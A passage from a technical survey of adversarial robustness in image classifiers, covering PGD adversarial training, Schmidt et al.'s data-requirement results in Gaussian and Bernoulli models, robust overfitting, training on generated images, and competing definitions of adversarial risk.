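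The MNIST network did much better at the far larger radius of 0.3. It classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which ran 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than compare pixels with fixed thresholds. This partly explains the network's robustness, because most MNIST pixels are close to black or white. An attack can raise a black pixel to at most 0.3 and lower a white one to no less than 0.7, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates them. Colour photographs rarely have such a gap. But thresholds alone were not enough even on MNIST. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

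Robustness also required larger networks. A simple boundary that separates two groups of points may still cut through the cubes around them, and a boundary that avoids the cubes may have to be much more complicated. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a very small network and kept doubling its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.7% to 45.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%.

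### Why measured robustness can be too high

An attack such as PGD gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, so it can't guarantee that the risk is small. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The same MNIST network scored 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step run of PGD and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried. Its worst-case accuracy on those test images is at most 89.3%, but it could be lower, and ruling that out requires other methods.

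The error matters even more during training, because the learner reduces only the loss that the attack finds. Weights that cause the attack to miss harmful inputs score just as well as weights that make those inputs harmless. Researchers call the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), plain training against FGSM, a one-step attack, ended with 0% robust accuracy at a radius of 12/255, while two modified one-step methods kept 30% and 32%.

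A perfect inner maximisation would leave a further difficulty, because PGD maximises cross-entropy while robust accuracy counts errors. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, showed that the two can disagree. Suppose there are ten classes and the adversary can choose between two perturbed images:

| | Probability of the correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Result |
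|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | correct |
| Image B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | error |

An adversary maximising cross-entropy picks A and misses the error at B. Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such a loss voids all guarantees of robustness. That goes too far when the worst cross-entropy in the ball is below ln 2, or about 0.69, because the correct class then has a probability above one half everywhere in the ball and no error is possible. But the objection applies to image classifiers with much higher worst-case losses, which are common.

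To remove the mismatch between the losses, they give the attacker a different objective. For each wrong class j, the attacker maximises the network's score for j minus its score for the correct class. If the largest difference it finds is positive, it has found an error, and if the true maximum is negative, no error exists in the ball. The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the input the attacker finds. The attacker still has to maximise a non-concave function with gradient steps, so failing to find an error doesn't prove that none exists.

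### Later attacks and current results

Evaluations have since become more standardised. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD, and another is a black-box attack, which doesn't need the network's gradients. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one specific defence. The paper behind it, *RobustBench*, cites a large study in which AutoAttack found more errors than the defences' inventors had in almost all of the original evaluations.

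*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the 2017 network's CIFAR-10 accuracy on RobustBench as 44%, about 2 points below the original figure, so the first-order conjecture was nearly right for that network.

PGD is less reliable as a general test. Bartoldson and colleagues note that accuracy under their 40-step PGD attack tends to be about 1 percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. But in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a network trained with a one-step method scored 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. Better gradient attacks can account for most of AutoAttack's strength. On the models in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), AutoAttack's other two attacks did not succeed on any example where its two PGD versions had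 failed. So attacks that use gradients may well be the ones to worry about, as Mądry and colleagues thought, but a standard PGD run is not always the strongest of them.

The best CIFAR-10 results at the same radius of 8/255 are now much higher than in 2017. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 98 models from RobustBench, and the most robust scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. It scored 93.6% on unaltered images, while the best ordinary classifier in the comparison scored 99.5%. RobustBench has no comparable ranking for MNIST.

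That 75.28% came from a small change to an adversarially trained network that had scored 73.71%. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) inserted an operation before the network's activation functions. It replaces any internal value close to its average over the training set with that average, which removes many of the small variations an attacker exploits. But the operation has a zero gradient wherever it acts, so some of the improvement could come from making gradient attacks less effective. Adaptive attacks can help determine whether it does.

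Most of the earlier progress took far more computation. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to the results of many smaller runs and predicted that accuracy will level off near 90%, however large the networks and datasets become. In a small test, people also classified about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some of the images no longer matched their original labels. Reaching 90% with the same methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

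Faster training methods are improving too, but they still produce less robust networks. The one-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* monitors training for signs of catastrophic overfitting, which had ruined about half of the runs without this monitoring. It reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack with a fairly small network, the best result among the fast methods in its comparison. A method with several attack steps did better but needed several times as much computation.

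## Why did Schmidt et al. find that robustness needs more data?

When Schmidt and colleagues used PGD to train a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, it classified nearly all the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was about 87% (the first version of the paper misprints this as an error rate). On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% accuracy under attack, with only a small gap between training and test images. Because the CIFAR-10 network could withstand attacks on the images it had trained on, Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 training images, which are plenty for ordinary accuracy, might be too few for robustness.

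### The definition and the Gaussian model

Schmidt et al.'s robust classification error is the adversarial risk with the 0-1 loss. They write B(x) for U(x). Their definition allows B(x) to be any set, but their theorems take it to be the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε.

To get exact answers, Schmidt and colleagues studied data much simpler than photographs. In their Gaussian model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

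x = yθ + noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of d numbers unknown to the learner, and the noise in each coordinate is independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. The two classes are therefore round clouds centred on θ and −θ. Since θ has length √d, its typical coordinate has size about 1, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). With σ that large, thousands of coordinates together predict the label very well, even though each one alone predicts it poorly.

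The natural learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get a vector w, and predicts the sign of w·x. In this model, one training example is enough for a standard error of at most 1%, with high probability. For a robust error of at most 1%, a constant times ε²√d examples are enough, as long as ε is no more than 1/4. (If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example is still enough.)

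Other learning algorithms can't do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2. At best, that is barely better than always answering +1, which is wrong on half the examples whether or not they are perturbed.

### The robust error of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the robust error in this model has an exact formula. The worst margin over the ℓ∞ ball is y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁, as in the earlier calculation with dual norms. Since x = yθ + noise, the ordinary margin y(w·x) is a normal variable with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. The adversary succeeds when this margin is at most ε‖w‖₁. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. Then

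robust error = Φ( (ε‖w‖₁ − w·θ) / (σ‖w‖₂) )

Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1, d is 10,000, σ is 3 and ε is 0.5. The learner averages m examples, so each coordinate of w is 1 plus noise with standard deviation 3/√m. With 10,000 coordinates, the sums in the formula stay close to their expected values:

| Examples m | w·θ | ε‖w‖₁ | σ‖w‖₂ | Standard error | Robust error |
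|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 12,627 | 949 | near 0 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 9,386 | 704 | near 0 | 19% |
| 3 | 10,000 | 8,031 | 600 | near 0 | 0.05% |
| 9 | 10,000 | 5,833 | 424 | near 0 | near 0 |

With one example, the classifier makes essentially no ordinary errors, because the mean margin is more than ten standard deviations above zero, but the adversary defeats it almost every time. About 37% of the classifier's weights have the wrong sign. The noise in the weights largely cancels out in the ordinary margin, but the adversary can exploit every weight, whatever its sign. The damage it does therefore grows with ‖w‖₁, which the noise makes two and a half times as large as it would be for w = θ. More examples shrink the noise and leave w·θ unchanged. A robust classifier does exist, since w = θ has a robust error of Φ(−16.7).

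The same reasoning shows where ε²√d comes from. When noise dominates the weights, the average size of a weight is about 0.8σ/√m, so the adversary can lower the margin by about 0.8εdσ/√m. The mean margin is about d, which exceeds this reduction once m exceeds 0.64ε²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a constant times √d, this threshold can be as large as a constant times ε²√d.

### Why other algorithms fail too

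The lower bound has to cover every possible learner, so its proof treats θ itself as random, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution:

1. After m examples, everything the learner can know about θ is a normal distribution centred on μ′, which is the sample mean multiplied by m/(m + σ²).
2. Given those examples, a new input with label +1 comes from a round normal cloud centred on μ′. One with label −1 comes from an identical cloud centred on −μ′.
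3. If no coordinate of μ′ is larger than ε in size, the adversary may subtract μ′ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on zero.
4. No classifier can tell two identical clouds apart, so half of its answers are wrong.

Each coordinate of μ′ is a normal variable with standard deviation √(m/(m + σ²)), and the largest of d such variables is roughly √(2 ln d) times that. Step 3 therefore works when m is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 ln d). Schmidt and colleagues use the smaller value ε²σ²/(8 ln d), for which step 3 works with probability at least 1 − 1/d.

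The adversary needs to know only the training examples, so the same two shifts work against every learning algorithm. Similarly, an adversarial example made for one real network often fools another. The proof also covers the case where there is no adversary at test time but θ has moved by up to ε in each coordinate since training.

The lower bound is weak at moderate dimensions. For the numbers in the table it is 0.03 examples, which rules out nothing. With ε = 0.5 and the noise set so that one example gives a standard classification error of 1%, the bound rules out learning robustly from one example only once d reaches about a million. The table shows that averaging fails with one example, which is a narrower claim than the theorem's.

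A learner who knew that every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1 could do far better there. It could use only the coordinates where the single training example exceeds 6 in absolute value, and give each a weight of 1 or −1 to match the example's sign. About 576 coordinates would remain, 478 of them with the right sign, and the robust error would be Φ((288 − 380)/72), or about 10%. Schmidt and colleagues mention this possibility. Their theorem concerns algorithms that must work for most values of θ, and an algorithm with built-in knowledge of real images may need less data. Real images may also be less noisy than the model's examples.

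The same gap has since been found for a different learner and metric. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without changing their weights. To come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error, they need one example for standard prediction but a number proportional to √d for robust prediction against an ℓ2 adversary. Both results concern particular distributions on which standard learning needs unusually few examples, so they are compatible with Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof that an adversary increases the worst-case number of examples over all distributions by at most a constant factor.

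### The Bernoulli model

If robustness always needed this much data, the good results on MNIST would be hard to explain. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model with two-valued inputs, the Bernoulli model. Each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and each coordinate of x equals the matching coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and its negative otherwise. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a low standard error.

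Linear classifiers need more data to be robust here, as they did in the Gaussian model. When ε is comparable to τ, they need about √d examples, up to a log factor. When ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on.

A non-linear first step removes the problem. The classifier replaces every non-negative coordinate with 1 and every negative one with −1. An adversary with ε below 1 can't push a coordinate across zero, so this step restores the original input exactly, and the robust error equals the standard error.

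If d = 10,000 and τ = 0.1, 60% of the coordinates agree with yθ on average. Even the best linear classifier, w = θ, then has a mean margin of 2τd = 2,000. The adversary can lower the margin by 10,000ε, so the classifier usually fails once ε passes 0.2. With thresholding, a classifier learned from a single example has a mean margin of about 400 and a standard deviation of about 98. It misclassifies roughly one input in 40,000 at any ε below 1.

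The two models need about the same amount of data for standard accuracy but very different amounts for robustness, so we can't infer from standard accuracy on a dataset how many examples robustness will take. The distribution also affects which classifiers need the extra data. In the Gaussian model all classifiers need it, while in the Bernoulli model only linear ones do.

### Smaller training sets

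Schmidt and colleagues then checked whether real datasets behave this way. They trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (over 600,000 photographs of house numbers). Each larger subset contained the smaller ones and kept the classes balanced. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several network sizes and training radii, because they wanted to measure the data rather than one particular network.

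On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took many more training examples with an attack than without one. SVHN is the most informative case because it's large enough for accuracy to level off as examples are added. Standard accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

They also replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholds, as the Bernoulli model suggests. The network then needed far fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1 it came close to the best results of the time, with no other change to the architecture or the training algorithm. The thresholds made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

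These experiments measure what PGD training achieves with a given number of images. A better method might achieve more with the same images, so the experiments, unlike the Gaussian theorem, can't establish a limit for every algorithm.

### Examples without labels

Collecting more images is often easy, but labelling them is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that in the Gaussian model the extra examples don't need labels. Their method, self-training, learns an ordinary classifier from the labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then trains on those guesses.

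This works because the ordinary classifier is already accurate. In the example with 10,000 coordinates, a classifier learned from one labelled example would almost certainly label eight more inputs correctly. The average of all nine would then be the same as if a person had labelled them. Two other papers reached similar conclusions. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses unlabelled inputs to find the line through θ and −θ, and a single labelled example to tell θ from −θ. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) shows that the number of unlabelled examples needed matches Schmidt and colleagues' figure for labelled ones, up to a constant.

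Carmon and colleagues' method needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only half come from the two clouds and the rest are pure noise, the method needs twice as many relevant inputs, and so four times as many inputs in total.

They tested self-training on CIFAR-10 by adding 500,000 unlabelled images from the larger collection that CIFAR-10 was taken from. With the same kind of robust training, the extra images raised accuracy from 55.4% to 62.5% under the strongest attack they used at ε = 8/255, and from 84.9% to 89.7% on unaltered images. Robust training was still necessary, because ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

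SVHN's 531,000 extra training images are labelled, which allowed a direct test of how much labels help. Adding these images without their labels improved robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

### Robust overfitting

The Gaussian model explains why a robust classifier may do worse on new data than on its training set, but not why further training should make its performance on new data worse. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that it does. Ordinary networks usually improve on test images, or at least do no worse, the longer they train. Under PGD training, the error on attacked test images reaches a minimum soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbs, while the error on attacked training images continues to fall. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting,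 which is different from the catastrophic overfitting that training on one-step attacks can cause.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the network from the point where it performed best. With early stopping, plain PGD training matched nearly all the more elaborate methods published since 2017, so much of their apparent progress had come from choosing when to stop. The lowest errors in the table slightly overstate the benefit of early stopping, because the stopping point was chosen using the test set. Penalties on the weights and standard data augmentation did no better than early stopping, and changing the size of the network didn't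 prevent the problem.

Robust overfitting is more severe at larger radii. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), it is pronounced on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and fairly mild at 2/255. This fits the Gaussian model, in which the data required grows with ε², but another possible explanation is that larger perturbations simply make training examples harder to fit without memorising them. Researchers haven't settled on a cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and identifies memorisation of examples that the network can't classify robustly as one key factor. It reports that early stopping and averaging the weights during training help only partly. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest trying a vote among several networks, each adversarially trained on a random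 half of the data, but it isn't known whether this would reduce robust overfitting.

### Generated images

The most effective remedy so far, according to Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, is to train on large numbers of artificial images. These come from a diffusion model, a generator that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in steps. For wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, the best results they list for the plain method show robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 rising with the number of generated images:

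| Generated images | Network (depth, width) | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34, 10 | 84.6% | 55.3% |
| 1 million | 28, 10 | 91.4% | 64.0% |
| 20 million | 28, 10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| 50 million | 70, 16 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Part of this improvement comes from differences in training time and from the last network's much larger size. But the first million images added almost 9 points, even with a slightly smaller network.

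Generated images also delay overfitting. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), a network trained without them performed best after 86 of 400 passes through the data. With 20 million generated images, the best network came at the end of training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on generated images alone, showing it each image only once. It beat the previous record, which was set by a network trained partly on real images.

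These results complicate the idea that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robustness. The diffusion model in Huang and colleagues' comparison learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so any information in its output came from those 50,000 images or from the generator's design. Generating extra data this way wouldn't help in the Gaussian model. A learner could estimate θ from one example, generate a million new examples around the estimate and average them, but the average would just be the original estimate.

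So a method with suitable built-in assumptions about images can reach at least 70% robust accuracy from the CIFAR-10 training set alone, compared with the 47% that Schmidt and colleagues measured. Huang and colleagues used those assumptions in a second way. They trained a classifier on only the real images while pushing its internal values towards those of the diffusion model. Robust accuracy rose from 55.3% to 57.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.6% to 89.2%.

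## Which label should a perturbed input be judged by?

Mądry, Schmidt and their colleagues compare the classifier's output at the perturbed input x′ with the label of the original input x. This makes sense if a small change never alters the right answer. Otherwise, their definition of risk may count a correct answer at x′ as an error.

### Three risks with the same ball

Suppose a function c gives the true label of every input, including inputs that never occur in the data. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the existing definitions of adversarial risk by what they compare f(x′) with. Each risk is the probability of drawing an x for which some x′ in the ball U(x) meets the condition in the table. The alternative names come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019).

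| Risk | The adversary succeeds if | Alternative name |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | constant-in-the-ball |
| Prediction-change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | |
| Error-region | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | exact-in-the-ball |

Mądry and Schmidt use corrupted-instance risk. The 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and co-workers that made adversarial examples famous used the prediction-change definition.

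Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and let the true label be 1 from 0.5 upwards. The classifier returns 1 only from 0.6 upwards, so its standard risk is 0.10. With ε = 0.05, the risks are:

| Risk | Inputs that count | This classifier | Perfect classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted-instance | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Prediction-change | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Error-region | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.20 | 0 |

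The adversary can move 0.48 to 0.52, where the true label is 1 but the classifier still returns 0. This counts as a successful attack under error-region risk but not under corrupted-instance risk, because 0 was the right label for 0.48. The classifier gets 0.52 wrong even without an attack, but 0.52 adds nothing to the prediction-change risk because the classifier returns 0 for every input the adversary can reach from there.

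Prediction-change risk does not depend on the true labels, so it is zero for a classifier that always returns 0. It is never larger than corrupted-instance risk, because if f gives two different answers inside a ball, at least one of them differs from c(x). Corrupted-instance risk also includes the inputs where f gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball, which here are those from 0.50 to 0.55. It therefore lies between the prediction-change risk and the sum of the prediction-change and standard risks. The popular training method TRADES minimises a sum of this kind, an ordinary loss plus a penalty for changes in the prediction. For regression with squared loss, *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression* (Peng and Yang, 2025) proves that a version of this sum, after subtracting the noise in the labels, equals a corrupted-instance risk up to a constant factor.

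If the true label never changes within a ball, corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk are equal. If the classifier is also right on all unaltered inputs, prediction-change risk is equal to both. Diochnos and colleagues think these conditions are reasonable for some image tasks but not in general.

When the conditions fail, the right choice depends on whether tampering can change the true label. Suppose three sensors always report the same bit unless an adversary flips one of them. If the true label is a fact that a faulty sensor can't change, a majority vote is ideal and has a corrupted-instance risk of 0. But if the true label is defined as whatever the first sensor reports, flipping that sensor changes the label but not the majority vote, so the vote's error-region risk is 1. Under this definition, a classifier that copies the first sensor has an error-region risk of 0 and a corrupted-instance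 risk of 1.

The definitions can also disagree about a classifier produced by a standard learning algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues used strings of 100 random bits as inputs and measured robustness as the average number of bits an adversary must flip to succeed. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines both risk and this measure in all three ways. Suppose the true label is 1 only if 20 particular bits are all 1. The learner starts with the rule "return 1 only if all 100 bits are 1" and drops a bit from the rule whenever an example with label 1 contradicts it. About one example in a million has label 1, so a training set of 7,232 almost never contains one, and the rule stays as it was. An adversary must flip about 50 bits to make this classifier return 1, but can make it wrong at x′ by flipping only the 10 or so zeros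 among the 20 relevant bits, because the true label is then 1 and the classifier still returns 0. The classifier looks five times as robust under the corrupted-instance definition as under the error-region one.

### When a perfect classifier has positive risk

In the example on the line, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.10 because the adversary can push any input between 0.45 and 0.55 across the true boundary. Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case, the parity function, which indicates whether the number of ones in a set of bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the answer, so at a radius of one bit the true function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

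If the radius is large enough, a useless classifier can have the lowest corrupted-instance risk. With ε = 0.3 on the line, the perfect classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.6, while always returning 0 has a risk of 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the limiting case, where the ball covers the whole space. A constant function then minimises corrupted-instance risk, whereas the true function minimises error-region risk.

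Corrupted-instance risk can be zero only if the two classes don't overlap and are at least 2ε apart, as Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. In ordinary space, if two inputs with labels 0 and 1 are less than 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, where any label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same goes for all inputs close enough to either of them, so the risk is positive. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around one class don't meet those around the other, so a classifier can give each set of balls its own label and have zero risk.

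Common image datasets seem to pass this test. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the smallest distance between images of different classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and a subset of ImageNet. Apart from a handful of noisy examples, this distance exceeded 2ε at the usual attack radii. In SVHN, removing three of the 73,257 training images left a minimum distance of 0.094, while a radius of 8/255 requires about 0.063. So a classifier with perfect accuracy under attack exists for these images. A larger sample could still contain closer pairs, and knowing that such a classifier exists doesn't provide a way to learn it.

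### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all the probability lies close to any set that holds a substantial share of it. This is called concentration of measure, and several proofs that adversarial examples are inevitable rely on it, but what those proofs establish depends on the definition of an adversarial example.

In a string of d = 10,000 random bits, the number of ones is roughly normal, with mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. Suppose a classifier is wrong exactly on the 1% of strings with the fewest ones, which have at most about 4,884. Half of all strings have no more than 5,000 ones, so about 117 flips or fewer can move any of them into the error region. An isoperimetric inequality shows that any other error region of the same size has at least as many strings within a given number of flips. Diochnos and colleagues conclude that, for large d, about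 1.17√d flips raise any classifier's error from 1% to 50%, and about 2.34√d raise it to 99%.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to all concentrated metric spaces. Let A(b) be the largest probability that can lie further than b from a set of probability at least one half. They proved that if a classifier's standard risk exceeds A(b), its error-region risk at radius b exceeds one half. If the error-region risk were at most one half, the inputs further than b from the error region would have probability at least one half. All but at most A(b) of the probability would then lie within b of those inputs. Since the error region has probability greater than A(b), part of it would also lie within b of them, which contradicts their being further than b from it.

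The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors, because a perfect classifier has no error region and its error-region risk is therefore zero at every radius. Mahloujifar and colleagues also proved a prediction-change version, which requires only that the classifier isn't almost constant. If no label covers more than 99% of the bit strings, then flipping a number of bits proportional to √d can change the prediction on 99% of them, even for a perfect classifier.

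Corrupted-instance risk is at least as large as prediction-change risk, so the second theorem's lower bound applies to it too. The theorem does not cover classifiers that give nearly every input the same label, but if the two classes are equally common, such a classifier is wrong at least 49% of the time. Therefore, no classifier has a corrupted-instance risk below 0.49 at that radius, although the true function has an error-region risk of zero.

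*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) divides the earlier inevitability results in the same way. A theorem by Ali Shafahi and colleagues for inputs in a cube uses the prediction-change definition, while another line of work assumes a non-empty error region.

These results can still apply when the adversary is computationally limited. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives a polynomial-time attack that changes on the order of √d coordinates when the coordinates are independent. The attack needs query access to both the classifier and the true function so that it can detect when it has reached an error.

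None of these theorems covers photographs. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers exist for a class of distributions that put most of their probability on very small regions. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real data and concluded that concentration can't be the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

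### Must robustness cost accuracy?

PGD training made Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network less accurate on unaltered images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that such a trade-off is unavoidable in a simple model and suggested that it may also occur in practice.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, replied that this definition can create the illusion of a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. If two inputs with different true labels are close together, an accurate classifier has to change its answer between them, and corrupted-instance risk penalises that change. They point out that people are both accurate and robust at recognising images.

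Their alternative uses a base classifier g, such as human vision. A perturbation is adversarial only if all of these hold:

- f agrees with g at x;
- g gives x′ the same label as x;
- f disagrees with g at x′.

When g is the true labelling in the example on the line, only the inputs from 0.60 to 0.65 count, so the first classifier has a risk of 0.05 and the perfect one has a risk of zero. Errors made before the attack count towards the standard risk. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires the true label to stay the same, but it counts existing errors as adversarial perturbations of size zero, so the first classifier's risk is 0.15.

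Suggala and colleagues prove that the trade-off disappears if g is Bayes optimal, meaning it gives the most probable label at each input. Choosing f = g then minimises the standard risk and makes the new adversarial risk zero.

For the old definition, the outcome depends on a margin condition, which requires some Bayes optimal classifier to give the same answer throughout the ε-ball around almost every input. If such a classifier exists, minimising the old risk does not reduce standard accuracy. Otherwise, giving the adversarial term enough weight in training produces a classifier that is no longer Bayes optimal. An experiment illustrated this with data spread over two squares 2 units apart, where the more likely label in each square had a probability of 0.7. The trained linear classifiers kept the lowest possible standard risk of 0.3 up to ε = 1, the distance from each square to the midline,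 but at larger radii the standard risk could rise.

The distances between classes in CIFAR-10 suggest that most of the trade-off on real images at ε = 8/255 doesn't come from the definition, because a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists at least for the images in the dataset. The definition may still matter for some of the roughly 10% of attacked images that people misclassified in the small test described earlier, but most of the gap between 75% and 100% robust accuracy remains unexplained.

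Suggala and colleagues describe a model in which ordinary training is not enough. The data vary along only a few of the d dimensions, and gradient descent never changes the weights on the other dimensions, which keep their random starting values. The resulting classifier is Bayes optimal on unaltered data, but an adversary who uses the other dimensions can fool it at least 95% of the time without changing the true label.

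### The labels nobody has

The main defence of corrupted-instance risk is practical. Gourdeau and colleagues, who prefer the error-region definition, concede that evaluating corrupted-instance loss requires only the classifier and the label of x. It also works when the same input can have different labels, so that no true function exists. Error-region loss requires the true label of every x′ the adversary might choose, so in PGD training somebody would have to label new images at every step of every attack. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition for this reason.

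The missing labels can make learning harder or even impossible. In an example from Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. Both rules have zero standard risk, and it is impossible to determine which is true from any amount of training data. But an adversary who flips one of the bits makes the rules disagree, so any classifier's error-region risks under the two possible truths add up to at least 1.

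Diochnos and colleagues answer that a definition shouldn't depend on what is easy to compute. In their view, we want to know the error-region risk, and the other two approximate it when the true labels are unavailable. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) uses error-region risk because, in its problems, a lot of the probability lies near the true boundary, where the approximation is poor.

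Others have tried to estimate the missing labels. Suggala and colleagues suggest using a "teacher" network in place of the base classifier. *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) proposes a risk that compares the model's probabilities at x′ with the true label probabilities at x′ instead of those at x. Both approaches need good label estimates at perturbed inputs, and a teacher that is easy to fool would supply wrong labels at the points an adversary is most likely to choose.

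## Is adversarial risk well defined in every metric space?

Adversarial risk with the 0-1 loss is the probability of drawing an input that the adversary can attack successfully. But probability theory does not assign a probability to every set of inputs, and in some metric spaces the set of attackable inputs doesn't have one, so the risk is undefined. This problem never arises for ordinary neural networks, but it does affect theorems about the best possible classifier, because they cover all classifiers. Pydi and Jog say that ignoring it has led to incorrect proofs.

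### Three ways to expand a region

With two labels, a classifier amounts to the region A of inputs that it labels 1. The adversary can attack an input with label 0 if the ball around that input meets A. The inputs for which this holds form the Minkowski expansion A⊕ε, the union of the closed balls of radius ε around the points of A. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions of inputs with labels 0 and 1, let both labels be equally likely, and write Aᶜ for everything outside A. Then

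adversarial risk = ½ p₀(A⊕ε) + ½ p₁(Aᶜ⊕ε)

Two similar expansions use dist(x, A), the greatest lower bound of the distances from x to points of A. If A is (0, 1], the numbers above 0 up to and including 1, the three expansions are:

| Expansion | Contains x if | Result for (0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Minkowski | some point of A is within ε of x | (−ε, 1 + ε] |
| Closed | dist(x, A) ≤ ε | [−ε, 1 + ε] |
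| Open | dist(x, A) < ε | (−ε, 1 + ε) |

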